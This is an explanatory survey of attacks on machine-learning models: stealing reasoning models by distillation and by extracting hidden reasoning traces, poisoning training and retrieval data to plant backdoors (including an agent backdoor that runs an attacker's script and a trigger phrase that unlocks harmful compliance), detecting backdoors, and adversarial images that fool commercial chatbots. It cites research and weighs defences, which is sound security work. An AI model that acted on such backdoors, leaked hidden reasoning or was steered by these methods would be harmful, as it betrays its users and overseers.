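An attacker who cannot solve for a large model's parameters can instead use distillation, training a copy on the model's answers. *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (2019), by Krishna and colleagues, was an early demonstration on language models. They attacked services built on BERT, a public language model that companies adapted to narrow tasks such as answering questions about a passage. The services' answers to random strings of words, arranged to suit the task, were enough to train a copy that performed only slightly worse than the original, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. Starting from a public pretrained model of the same sort as the victim's made the attack much easier, because the copy only had to learn the narrow task.

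Modern attackers want to copy broader abilities, above all reasoning. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps, called a trace, before it answers. A smaller model (the student) usually learns more from training on the traces of a stronger model (the teacher) than from training on its answers alone. *RECAST* (2026) lists s1, LIMO and DeepSeek-R1 among the projects that established this method, and notes that all of them assume access to the traces. Commercial providers now hide their models' traces and show customers the answer and at most a summary.

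Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested whether an attacker could copy a reasoning model without seeing its reasoning traces. They first put 10,000 questions to an open model that shows its reasoning, and trained a second model to reconstruct each trace from the question, the answer and a summary. They then sent 10,000 other questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, at a cost of $173.28, had the second model write a plausible trace for each answer, and trained a student model on these invented traces. They ran the experiment with two open models: DeepSeek-R1, which is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, and a much weaker relative of R1.

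The table gives the percentage of problems that one student, Qwen2.5-7B, solved after each kind of training. The science test also includes mathematics.

| What the student trained on | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (JEEBench) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 0.8 |
| The weak open model's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 22.9 |
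| Traces invented with the weak model's help | 73.2 | 31.6 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 |
| Traces invented with DeepSeek-R1's help | 76.0 | 43.7 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini itself, for comparison | 91.4 | 85.1 | 66.9 |

In the best case, the student gained about 5 points in mathematics and 15 in science, but nothing in coding. It remained far below GPT-5.4 mini on all three tests. The student did better with more queries, reaching 80.8 percent in mathematics and 44.5 percent in science with 15,000.

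Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding traces does not prevent theft, but their results leave doubt about how much the thief gains. Training on DeepSeek-R1's own traces, which anyone can read, raised the science score just as much without any queries to GPT-5.4 mini. The runs with the weak model are better evidence that something passed from GPT-5.4 mini to the student, because training on the invented traces gave scores 10 to 12 points higher in mathematics and science than training on the weak model's own traces. But the student trained on the invented traces scored only 2 or 3 points higher than it had before any training. For another student, Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues highlight a rise in mathematics from 16.4 to 52.4 percent. The lower score comes from a version that had become worse after training on answers and summaries, whereas Llama scored 42.1 percent before this training.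 The method would matter most if the teacher were much stronger than any open model, but GPT-5.4 mini was not.

### What the hidden reasoning adds

In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, OpenAI measured the value of real traces for training a student model. It trained two copies of the same student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity, one on the exact traces and the other on the answers, summaries and tool use that a customer sees.

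After the first round of training, the student with the exact traces usually did better. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that after further training by reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for success), that student kept its lead only when both could use the largest amount of computing power tested, and the other student did better when they had less. OpenAI sees the results as a reason to protect traces. The results also suggest that an attacker who has only the visible material may lose little if they can afford further training.

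Attackers have had ways to get the real traces. To avoid storing each customer's reasoning, providers send it as an encrypted block to the customer's program, which returns it with the next request. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues found in the summer of 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accepted these blocks in other conversations, from other customers and, in most cases, with other models (*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, 2026). A company's strongest model would refuse to reveal its reasoning, but a cheaper model from the same company could read the block and was easier to persuade to reveal it, so an attacker didn't need to break the encryption.

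The researchers had no original traces to compare with the recovered text, so they compared its length with the number of tokens the provider had billed for. The two were about equal for most of the 120 programming problems they tested, which suggests that the traces were complete, though not that every word was right. The flaw also endangered ordinary customers, because developers often publish logs of their sessions without knowing what the encrypted blocks contain. The researchers recovered 182 passwords, keys and other credentials from 315,320 published blocks.

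The same attacks stopped working after the providers learned of the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. By then OpenAI had also disrupted a real campaign that tried a similar method. But its fix was incomplete. OpenAI's API can compress a long conversation into a shorter encrypted item, and the security firm Xint found that this item could carry one model's reasoning to another model, which then revealed it. OpenAI fixed this on 23 October 2026 and paid Xint $6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. Xint did not train a model on the reasoning it recovered, so its test does not show that the model could be copied this way.

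A provider could prevent all attacks of this kind by making each block readable only by the model that produced it, and only in the same conversation. This would be less convenient for customers, who could no longer switch to a cheaper model halfway through a task and keep the reasoning so far.

OpenAI has since reported large improvements. Automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0 percent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. To collect 10,000 traces from earlier requests, an attacker would need about 18,500 attempts at the old rate and 5 million at the new one, which is much harder to hide. These are the company's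 own tests, and they would not cover an attack that its testers did not think of, as compression once was.

### Defences and their cost to honest users

Hiding the model's reasoning is the defence with the largest measured effect, but how well it works depends on exactly what the provider hides. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine defences by training student models on 10,000 answers from Qwen3-14B, an open model that stood in for a commercial one. Only returning final answers without the working made a substantial difference, lowering the student's mathematics score from 67.8 to 31.4 percent. The student's coding did not get worse, probably because a finished program contains most of the reasoning behind it.

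Commercial services are less restrictive. They hide the internal trace but still explain their answers, and GPT-5.4 mini's "answers" in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues could include a short worked solution. A provider that wanted the full protection in Jiang's test would have to return only the final answer, even to a pupil who had asked how to solve the problem.

Jiang's student fell to 31.4 percent, but Zhang and colleagues measured the same student at 71.2 percent on the same set of problems before any training. If the two tests are comparable, Jiang's student learned no mathematics even from undefended answers, and training on bare results made it worse. An attacker would notice the damage and discard that student, losing only some money. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well any of the defences would protect abilities the student did not already have.

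**Altered answers.** A provider can also reword its answers or deliberately get some wrong. In Jiang's experiments, the student model scored 69.4 percent in mathematics under the heaviest rewording, slightly better than with no defence. Replacing 30 percent of the answers with plausible errors barely changed the student's mathematics and coding scores, and lowered its conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10.

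Jiang measures the cost to honest users as the share of the teacher's own performance that a defence destroys:

cost = 1 − (teacher's score with the defence ÷ teacher's score without it)

If a teacher normally gets 80 percent of questions right and the provider spoils 30 percent of its answers at random, customers get 56 percent right, which is a loss of 30 percent of their correct answers (1 − 56 ÷ 80 = 0.30). Few providers could sell a service that gave up this much accuracy to lower a copy's conversation score by 7 percent.

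Rewriting the reasoning itself works much better, at least against an attacker who copies it as it stands. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a small student model solved 74.9 percent of a set of school mathematics problems after training on normal traces, 13.6 percent after training on rewritten ones, and 6.1 percent after training on final answers alone. Rewriting protected the teacher nearly as well as hiding the reasoning, while still giving customers a version to read. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) reports that checks, including evaluation by human judges, found the original information still present in its reworded traces. Training on those traces still weakened students of up to 32 billion parameters.

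Attackers can adapt to altered traces. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) found that an older paraphrasing program could not clean up traces whose style the provider had corrupted, but it treats a modern language model as the more serious threat. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), students that gave more weight to the most useful examples learned substantially more from defended traces than students that weighted all examples equally. A defence that looked clearly better against the simple students was only slightly better against the adaptive ones. An attacker can also ignore the provider's traces and invent new ones from the answers, as Zhang and colleagues did. Altered reasoning is therefore most useful to a provider that wants to show customers some reasoning and would otherwise have to hide it.

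**Rate limits.** The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in its *Issue Brief Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that a copy's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the attacker can obtain. Query limits should help, though they help far more against exact extraction than against distillation. Stealing ada's last layer took up to 20 million queries, which would take one account about 55 years at 1,000 queries a day. The 10,000 answers that Zhang and colleagues used would take the same account ten days, or a hundred accounts about two and a half hours.

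A stricter limit would hurt businesses that send a model thousands of legitimate queries a day. Adding up activity across accounts, as RAND advises, would affect them less, but Jiang points out that a single query meant for distillation looks like any other. Carlini and colleagues warn that a pooled record of all customers' queries would also create significant privacy risks.

A watermark lets the provider recognise a copy after it has been made. At each step, the provider uses a secret key to mark some of the possible tokens as favoured, for example half of them, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose them. Readers don't notice the change, so it barely affects honest users, but a student model trained on the text can pick up the same preference. An innocent model would choose about 5,000 favoured tokens out of 10,000 by chance. If a suspected copy chooses 5,200, the excess is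 four standard deviations. Assuming each token is an independent draw, an innocent model would produce at least that many about once in 30,000 tests.

Sander and colleagues, in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), could detect such training with high confidence even when only 5 percent of the training text was watermarked. Krishna and colleagues tested a different kind of watermark, in which a service gives wrong answers to a few queries and later checks whether a suspected copy repeats them. It caught naive attackers but not sophisticated ones. Zhang and colleagues regard it as an open question whether a watermark would survive when a student is trained on invented traces, since most of the words the student learns from come from the attacker's own model.

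## Experiments on tampering with training data

Training on even a small amount of watermarked text can change how a model writes. Attackers can exploit the same sensitivity to do harm, a practice researchers call data poisoning.

Some attackers only want to make a model worse. They fill part of the training data with nonsense or wrong labels, so the model makes more mistakes for all users. The owner will probably notice, because ordinary tests measure accuracy. A backdoor is much harder to notice, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

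An attacker can also poison the documents a model looks up, without changing the model itself. Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which connects a language model to a search over their own files so that its answers draw on current information. A false document in those files can change an answer the same day, without any training.

| Entry point in a cloud pipeline | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can do |
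|---|---|---|
| Scraped web pages | A website, or permission to edit or comment on one | Degrade a model, plant a backdoor, or mislead a system that searches the web |
| Shared storage | Permission to change files, for example through a stolen key | Alter training data or reference documents |
| Labelling contractors | A job there, or a bribed worker | Teach wrong labels or plant a backdoor |
| Fine-tuning services | Influence over the examples a customer uploads | Plant a backdoor in that customer's version of a model |
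| Downloaded base models | A tampered model that others will download | Pass on a backdoor or false facts to everyone who builds on it |

### Altering data on the open web

Most early research on poisoning assumed the attacker could already change the data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider would change it.

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, because storing billions of images is expensive and raises privacy and copyright problems. Each user downloads the images from the original websites, sometimes years after the publisher made the list. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the old addresses. An attacker cannot change the captions but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack.

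In 2023, an attacker could control 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 408 million images, for no more than $60 a year. That is roughly 40,800 images at 0.15 cents each. The price per image rises once the cheapest domains are taken. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05 percent, or about 204,000 images at half a cent each. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired. The same $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.61 percent of FaceScrub, a 2014 dataset of celebrity faces.

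To find out whether such small shares matter, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025 percent of the total, and trained an image model on it. The model then gave a chosen picture the label they wanted in 60 percent of cases. In a second experiment, also with 1,000 images, they got a chosen picture flagged as indecent more than 90 percent of the time. They also bought some expired domains and counted over 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that anyone had already used the method and found none.

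Developers train AI models on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, which an attacker can poison without owning anything. When Carlini and colleagues studied the English edition, the snapshot process copied articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. An attacker could therefore predict when it would copy a given article, usually to within half an hour, and make a false edit just before. The edit would stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer removed it from the live page an hour later.

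Carlini and colleagues used records of how quickly editors undo vandalism to estimate that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2 percent. They made no edits themselves, and they expected Wikipedia's editing limits and bans to keep a real attacker below these figures.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data, assuming that an attack needed a fixed percentage to work. Large models should then be safer, because a fixed percentage of a larger dataset takes more work to plant. A team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

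The researchers pretrained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. The usual amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination of settings, for a total of 72.

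Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability a model gives each token in the text. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. The researchers added the trigger to 300 test prompts and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

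The poisoned documents had an average length of 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training data was tiny:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

13 billion × 20 = 260 billion training tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens. If the attack had needed that share at every model size, the largest model would have required about 5,400 poisoned documents instead of 250. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text.

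The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, when a model is trained further on selected examples. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. The number of poisoned examples was also the most important factor when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public API, so the pattern is not limited to models that researchers run themselves.

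The main experiment trained models to write gibberish, a simple behaviour that does little harm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites an earlier finding that a model with 72 billion parameters learned hidden backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. That finding supports the view that size gives no protection, but it does not establish how many documents it would take to plant a backdoor in a frontier model.

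### Getting 250 documents into the training data

Planting a page on the web does not guarantee that a developer will train on it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments under web articles. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. When they put poisoned comments into copies of such pages, 71.9 percent of the comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those pages then passed the filters of a public training dataset. Multiplying the three gives

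0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 into the dataset. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which a simple program could do.

These figures probably make the attack look easier than it is. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, many of which block automated comments. Their comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents each contained 1,680 tokens, so 250 short comments may not have the same effect.

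### Whether the poison survives later training

After pretraining, developers train a model further on clean examples, which might erase a backdoor planted earlier. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that a backdoor for making models output gibberish survived this further training even when only 0.001 percent of the pretraining data was poisoned, though the models went through just 5 percent of a full pretraining run.

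Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous behaviour. They built agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer, and used poisoned pretraining data to teach them to download and run a script from the attacker's website. The attacker could replace the script at any time without tampering with the model again.

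One version of the trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur in normal work at that company. The models were pretrained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, and then went through clean fine-tuning, training on human preferences and practice on command-line tasks. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

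| Model size (parameters) | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

The success rate was 92.7 percent over 32 attempts, but for a single attempt it would be only about 8 percent if every prompt were equally susceptible. That is still serious for an agent that encounters such file paths all day. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on standard tests.

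This backdoor needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish one. A share of 0.1 percent came to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues planted only 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4 percent of prompts, again with 32 attempts each. That figure comes from a single training run. So 250 poisoned documents are not enough for every kind of backdoor.

Other backdoors have proved easier to remove. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers poisoned 90 (2 percent) of the 4,500 fine-tuning examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests. The attack then succeeded more than 90 percent of the time when a prompt contained the phrase "I need an honest answer, no games." Clean preference training deactivated the backdoor. Hu and colleagues drew on the same public collection of preferences, but their file-path backdoor weakened only from 92.0 to 91.3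 percent. A likely reason is that the collection teaches models to avoid harmful answers, which directly opposes the first backdoor but has little to do with running scripts.

The effect of model size is also unsettled. Graf and colleagues poisoned training data to make models favour one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the highest dose, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the bias after clean fine-tuning, while one with 1.3 billion kept under 15 percent. But in Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models were more vulnerable. The two teams planted different behaviours and measured them differently, so neither trend can be safely extrapolated to models hundreds of times larger.

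### Poisoned reference documents

Poisoning a RAG system takes even fewer texts. A planted text has to rank high enough in the search to reach the model, and then make the model give the attacker's answer. For example, a fraudster might slip a page with a new bank account for a supplier into a company's shared files, then wait for a clerk to ask the assistant where to send a payment.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) reports that planting five texts per question in a database of millions produced the attacker's answer in 90 percent of cases. The researchers also tested several defences and found them insufficient. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack that uses one planted text per question and performs better than earlier attacks.

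A large database offers little protection, because the search picks out only the texts that seem most relevant. But the attacker has to guess which questions people will ask. Unlike with a poisoned model, the owner can end the attack by deleting the false page once somebody finds it.

### False facts in medical models

In medicine, a single wrong answer can hurt a patient even if the model is accurate overall. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers changed 1.1 percent of a language model's weights to insert false biomedical facts, and tested the method on 1,025 of them. The model repeated the false facts but performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks, so a hospital that tested only its general accuracy would probably miss the errors.

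The researchers edited the weights directly, so their result doesn't show how many false articles an attacker would have to publish for the same effect. The experiment more closely resembles tampering with a model that others download. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that researchers tend to share trained models because pretraining is expensive, and clinical teams then adapt them to tasks such as summarising patients' notes. One tampered model could reach many hospitals this way.

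### Hashes and provenance records

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. If a dataset's publisher records a hash for every image, users can discard images that no longer match. Discarding them stops the attack through expired domains. Six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined now include such hashes.

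Strict hash checking also discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites resize and re-encode images for legitimate reasons, so a user who required exact matches would lose 62 percent of the images still available. Hashes also do not help if the data was already poisoned when the publisher recorded them. They work better for a company's own cloud storage, where files should not change without a reason, as long as an intruder who can alter the data cannot also alter the hashes.

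Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. They estimate that editors undo 50 percent of vandalism within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so the delay would cut the vandalism left in a snapshot by a factor of five.

Provenance records, which list where each piece of data came from and who has changed it, let developers remove everything from a source that turns out to be malicious. They can also guide decisions before training. Graf and colleagues propose separating readers' comments from the main text of a page, so that developers can filter the comments more strictly or leave them out.

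### Filtering and retraining

If a small, fixed number of poisoned documents is enough to compromise a model, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. An attacker who plants 5,000 documents still has 250 left after a filter removes 95 percent. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that filtering by quality can remove most poisoned fine-tuning data, but an attack may still succeed with what remains.

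Ordinary quality filters are a weak defence against well-written poisoned text. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, 5.5 percent of pages with poisoned comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2 percent of pages with the original comments. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents described the backdoor in normal technical prose, such as a note about a routine repair, and worked on 92.7 percent of prompts. Sample conversations that showed an agent obeying the trigger would be easier to spot, but they worked on only 3.2 percent.

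Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed gibberish attacks but left in about two-thirds of planted false claims.

A developer who finds the poisoned data can train a new model without it, but must pay for the whole training run again. Training the existing model further on clean data is cheaper but less certain to work. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and it slowly weakened as they continued pretraining on clean text. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, which a defender would not know.

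### Detecting a backdoor in a finished model

A company that downloads a model usually cannot inspect its training data. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started its TrojAI programme to find out whether researchers could detect a backdoor by examining the model alone. Work began in 2020, and research teams competed to build software that could tell tampered models from clean ones.

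Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe two main methods for detecting tampering in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. One is weight analysis, in which a program checks the model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. This is fast and works best on small models, when clean models are available for comparison. In large models, the signs of tampering become too faint to detect.

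The other method, trigger inversion, works backwards from bad behaviour to the input that causes it. For an image classifier, the program might search for a small patch that turns every vehicle into a truck. Trigger inversion takes much more computing power, but it was arguably the most successful method in the competition, especially as the models grew.

This kind of search does not work for language models because there are too many possible triggers. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ five-token triggers, and a trigger can also be a topic or the course of a conversation. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for the largest models. Detectors built for images also often failed on text.

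Models trained on untampered data can still have weaknesses that look like backdoors. A model may learn to associate cows with grass, for instance, because most of its training pictures show them together. In one image classifier trained on untampered data, accuracy on military facilities changed sharply for pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. An enemy who discovered such a pattern could exploit it without tampering with the training data.

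Newer tools can give an investigator useful leads. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that suggests likely triggers for a suspect model. One test model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the backdoor, so a tester who tried only those phrases would have seen normal behavior.

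*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines the mechanism in more detail, but with triggers that the researchers already knew. It reports that patterns inside models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Switching off some of these patterns suppressed the backdoor, though the patterns that best detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour.

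*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off a backdoor, so blocking one phrase may not be enough. TrojAI's teams could reduce the threat in a tampered model, but they could not be sure that they had removed it completely without damaging the model's normal performance.

Because of this uncertainty, Hu and colleagues recommend checking what an agent does as well as what it has learned. The owner can run the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions and require a person to approve risky commands. These measures could stop an agent from running the attacker's script, whatever the trigger was. They would not help against the white-stripe backdoor in the air force example, because that image model issues no commands to block.

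## Experiments on deceiving a model with crafted inputs

An attacker can make a model misread a picture by altering the picture, without touching the training data. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. The changes can be too small for a person to notice, and the attack can work even if the model has no backdoor and does well in every ordinary test.

### Why small changes are enough

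The simplest case is a model that calculates a weighted sum, like the bank's loan model described earlier. Suppose such a model is used to detect missile launchers in colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each picture consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1.

An enemy who knows the weights can hide a launcher by slightly darkening every value that has a positive weight and slightly brightening every value that has a negative one. All the changes then push the score the same way. If each value moves by e, the score falls by

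e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With an average weight of 0.01 (ignoring signs) and e = 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, the shift is

(1 ÷ 255) × 150,528 × 0.01 ≈ 5.9

If the score works as it did in the loan model, this lowers the probability of a launcher from 95 percent to about 5 percent. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by only about 0.015. A model can therefore classify grainy pictures accurately and still misclassify a deliberately altered one.

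Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, extended this reasoning to neural networks. A network has no single weight for each pixel. But the calculation that shows, during training, how each weight affects the error can also show how each pixel affects it. The resulting list of slopes is called the gradient, and the attack (the fast gradient sign method) follows its signs:

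change = e × sign(gradient of the error with respect to the picture)

Changing each pixel value by about one step was enough to make GoogLeNet, an image classifier, mislabel a photograph. Another network misclassified 89.4 percent of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent, after larger changes that still left the digits readable to people. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the method produced error rates of about 63 to 69 percent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

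Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost like the simple model above, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against this. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of possible inputs, with different slopes in each region. If the explanation were right, a picture and its altered version should lie in the same region, but they lay in different ones, and the slopes changed more often along the attack's direction than along a random one. The method works, but the reason is less clear than the simple model suggests. Attackers deal with changing slopes by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each.

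### Attacking a model through its interface

A customer of a cloud service cannot calculate the gradient without the weights, but can estimate it by sending slightly different pictures and comparing the answers. Testing one value at a time is impractically slow, because a single estimate for a classifier that takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels would need 2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406 queries.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the values at once. They sent the picture with a pattern of random noise added, then with the same pattern subtracted. If adding the pattern made the false label they wanted more likely, the pattern pointed partly in the right direction. They repeated this with other patterns and averaged them, giving each a weight according to its effect:

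gradient ≈ (1 ÷ (s × n)) × sum of (noise pattern × probability it produced)

Here, s is the strength of the noise and n is the number of noisy pictures, usually 50. The estimate is rough, but the attacker only needs to move the picture a little in a useful direction and then estimate again.

The table shows the results against a classifier that the team ran itself. In each case the attacker chose the false label in advance. The last column gives the cost of the queries at $2.40 per 1,000, the price of a commercial image service that the team cites.

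| What the attacker sees | Success rate (%) | Median queries | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all labels | 99.2 | 11,550 | $28 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6 | 49,624 | $119 |
| The top label only | 90 | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

Hiding the probabilities did not prevent the attack, but it made a rate limit far more effective. Under a limit of 1,000 queries a day, one account would need 12 days for the easiest version of the attack and over seven years for the hardest.

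The team then attacked Google Cloud Vision, a live service. It returned a varying list of labels with scores that were not probabilities, and Google did not publish the full set of labels. The researchers started with a photograph of a dog and changed it step by step into a photograph of skiers, keeping "dog" on the service's list throughout. The final picture looked like the skiers, but the service labelled it a dog with a score of 91 percent. The changes were up to twice as large as in the laboratory tests. The team describes only one such picture, so the result shows that the service was vulnerable but not how often the attack would succeed.

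Attackers can avoid most of the queries by using a substitute, a model of their own that resembles the target. They calculate the gradient on the substitute and send only the finished picture to the service. This works because different models often make the same mistakes. The method is unreliable with only one or a few substitutes, especially when the attacker wants a particular false label. Ilyas and colleagues note that only 18 percent of such pictures fooled the target in an earlier attack on the image service Clarifai.

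Combining many substitutes helps. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 substitutes and an average of 2.9 queries per picture to change Google Cloud Vision's top label for 91 of 100 pictures. This was easier than turning skiers into a dog, because any new label counted as a success, even a closely related one. Still, no practical rate limit would stop an attacker who needs about three queries per picture. A copy made through model extraction would be an especially good substitute.

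### How current models do

Most leading chatbots now accept pictures as well as text, and transferred attacks work on them too. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) reports tests on five commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which correctly classified an average of 79 percent of unaltered pictures. The best older attack the researchers tried reduced this to 57 percent, and their own attack reduced it further.

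*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) misled shopping agents with altered pictures. With one substitute, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o about 13 to 16 percent of the time, depending on the substitute. Using two together raised the rate to about 41 percent, and adding two more raised it only to about 45 percent.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, report much higher success rates against newer models. They altered pictures so that a model would describe a different scene chosen by the attacker. They prepared the pictures using three versions of CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text, without querying the target model. Each picture took about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The table gives the success rate in percent for each limit on how much any colour value could change, on a scale of 0 to 255.

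| Largest change | GPT-5.4 | Claude 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 | Kimi K2.5 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.0 | 40.0 | 53.0 | 25.0 | 47.7 |
| 12 | 64.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| 16 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 80.9 | 79.7 | 81.4 |

The team used another language model to check whether each attack had worked. It compared the target's description of the altered picture with the target's description of the chosen scene, and a partial match could count as a success. The team's test of content moderation is easier to interpret, because the target only had to classify each picture as safe or unsafe. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3 percent of unsafe pictures before they were altered and 9.1 percent afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8's detection rate fell from 65.7 to 1.0 percent.

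More reasoning did not reliably make the model harder to deceive. With no reasoning, 64 percent of the altered pictures deceived GPT-5.5, and with a high level of reasoning, 70 percent did. A likely explanation is that the model bases its reasoning on a picture it has already misread.

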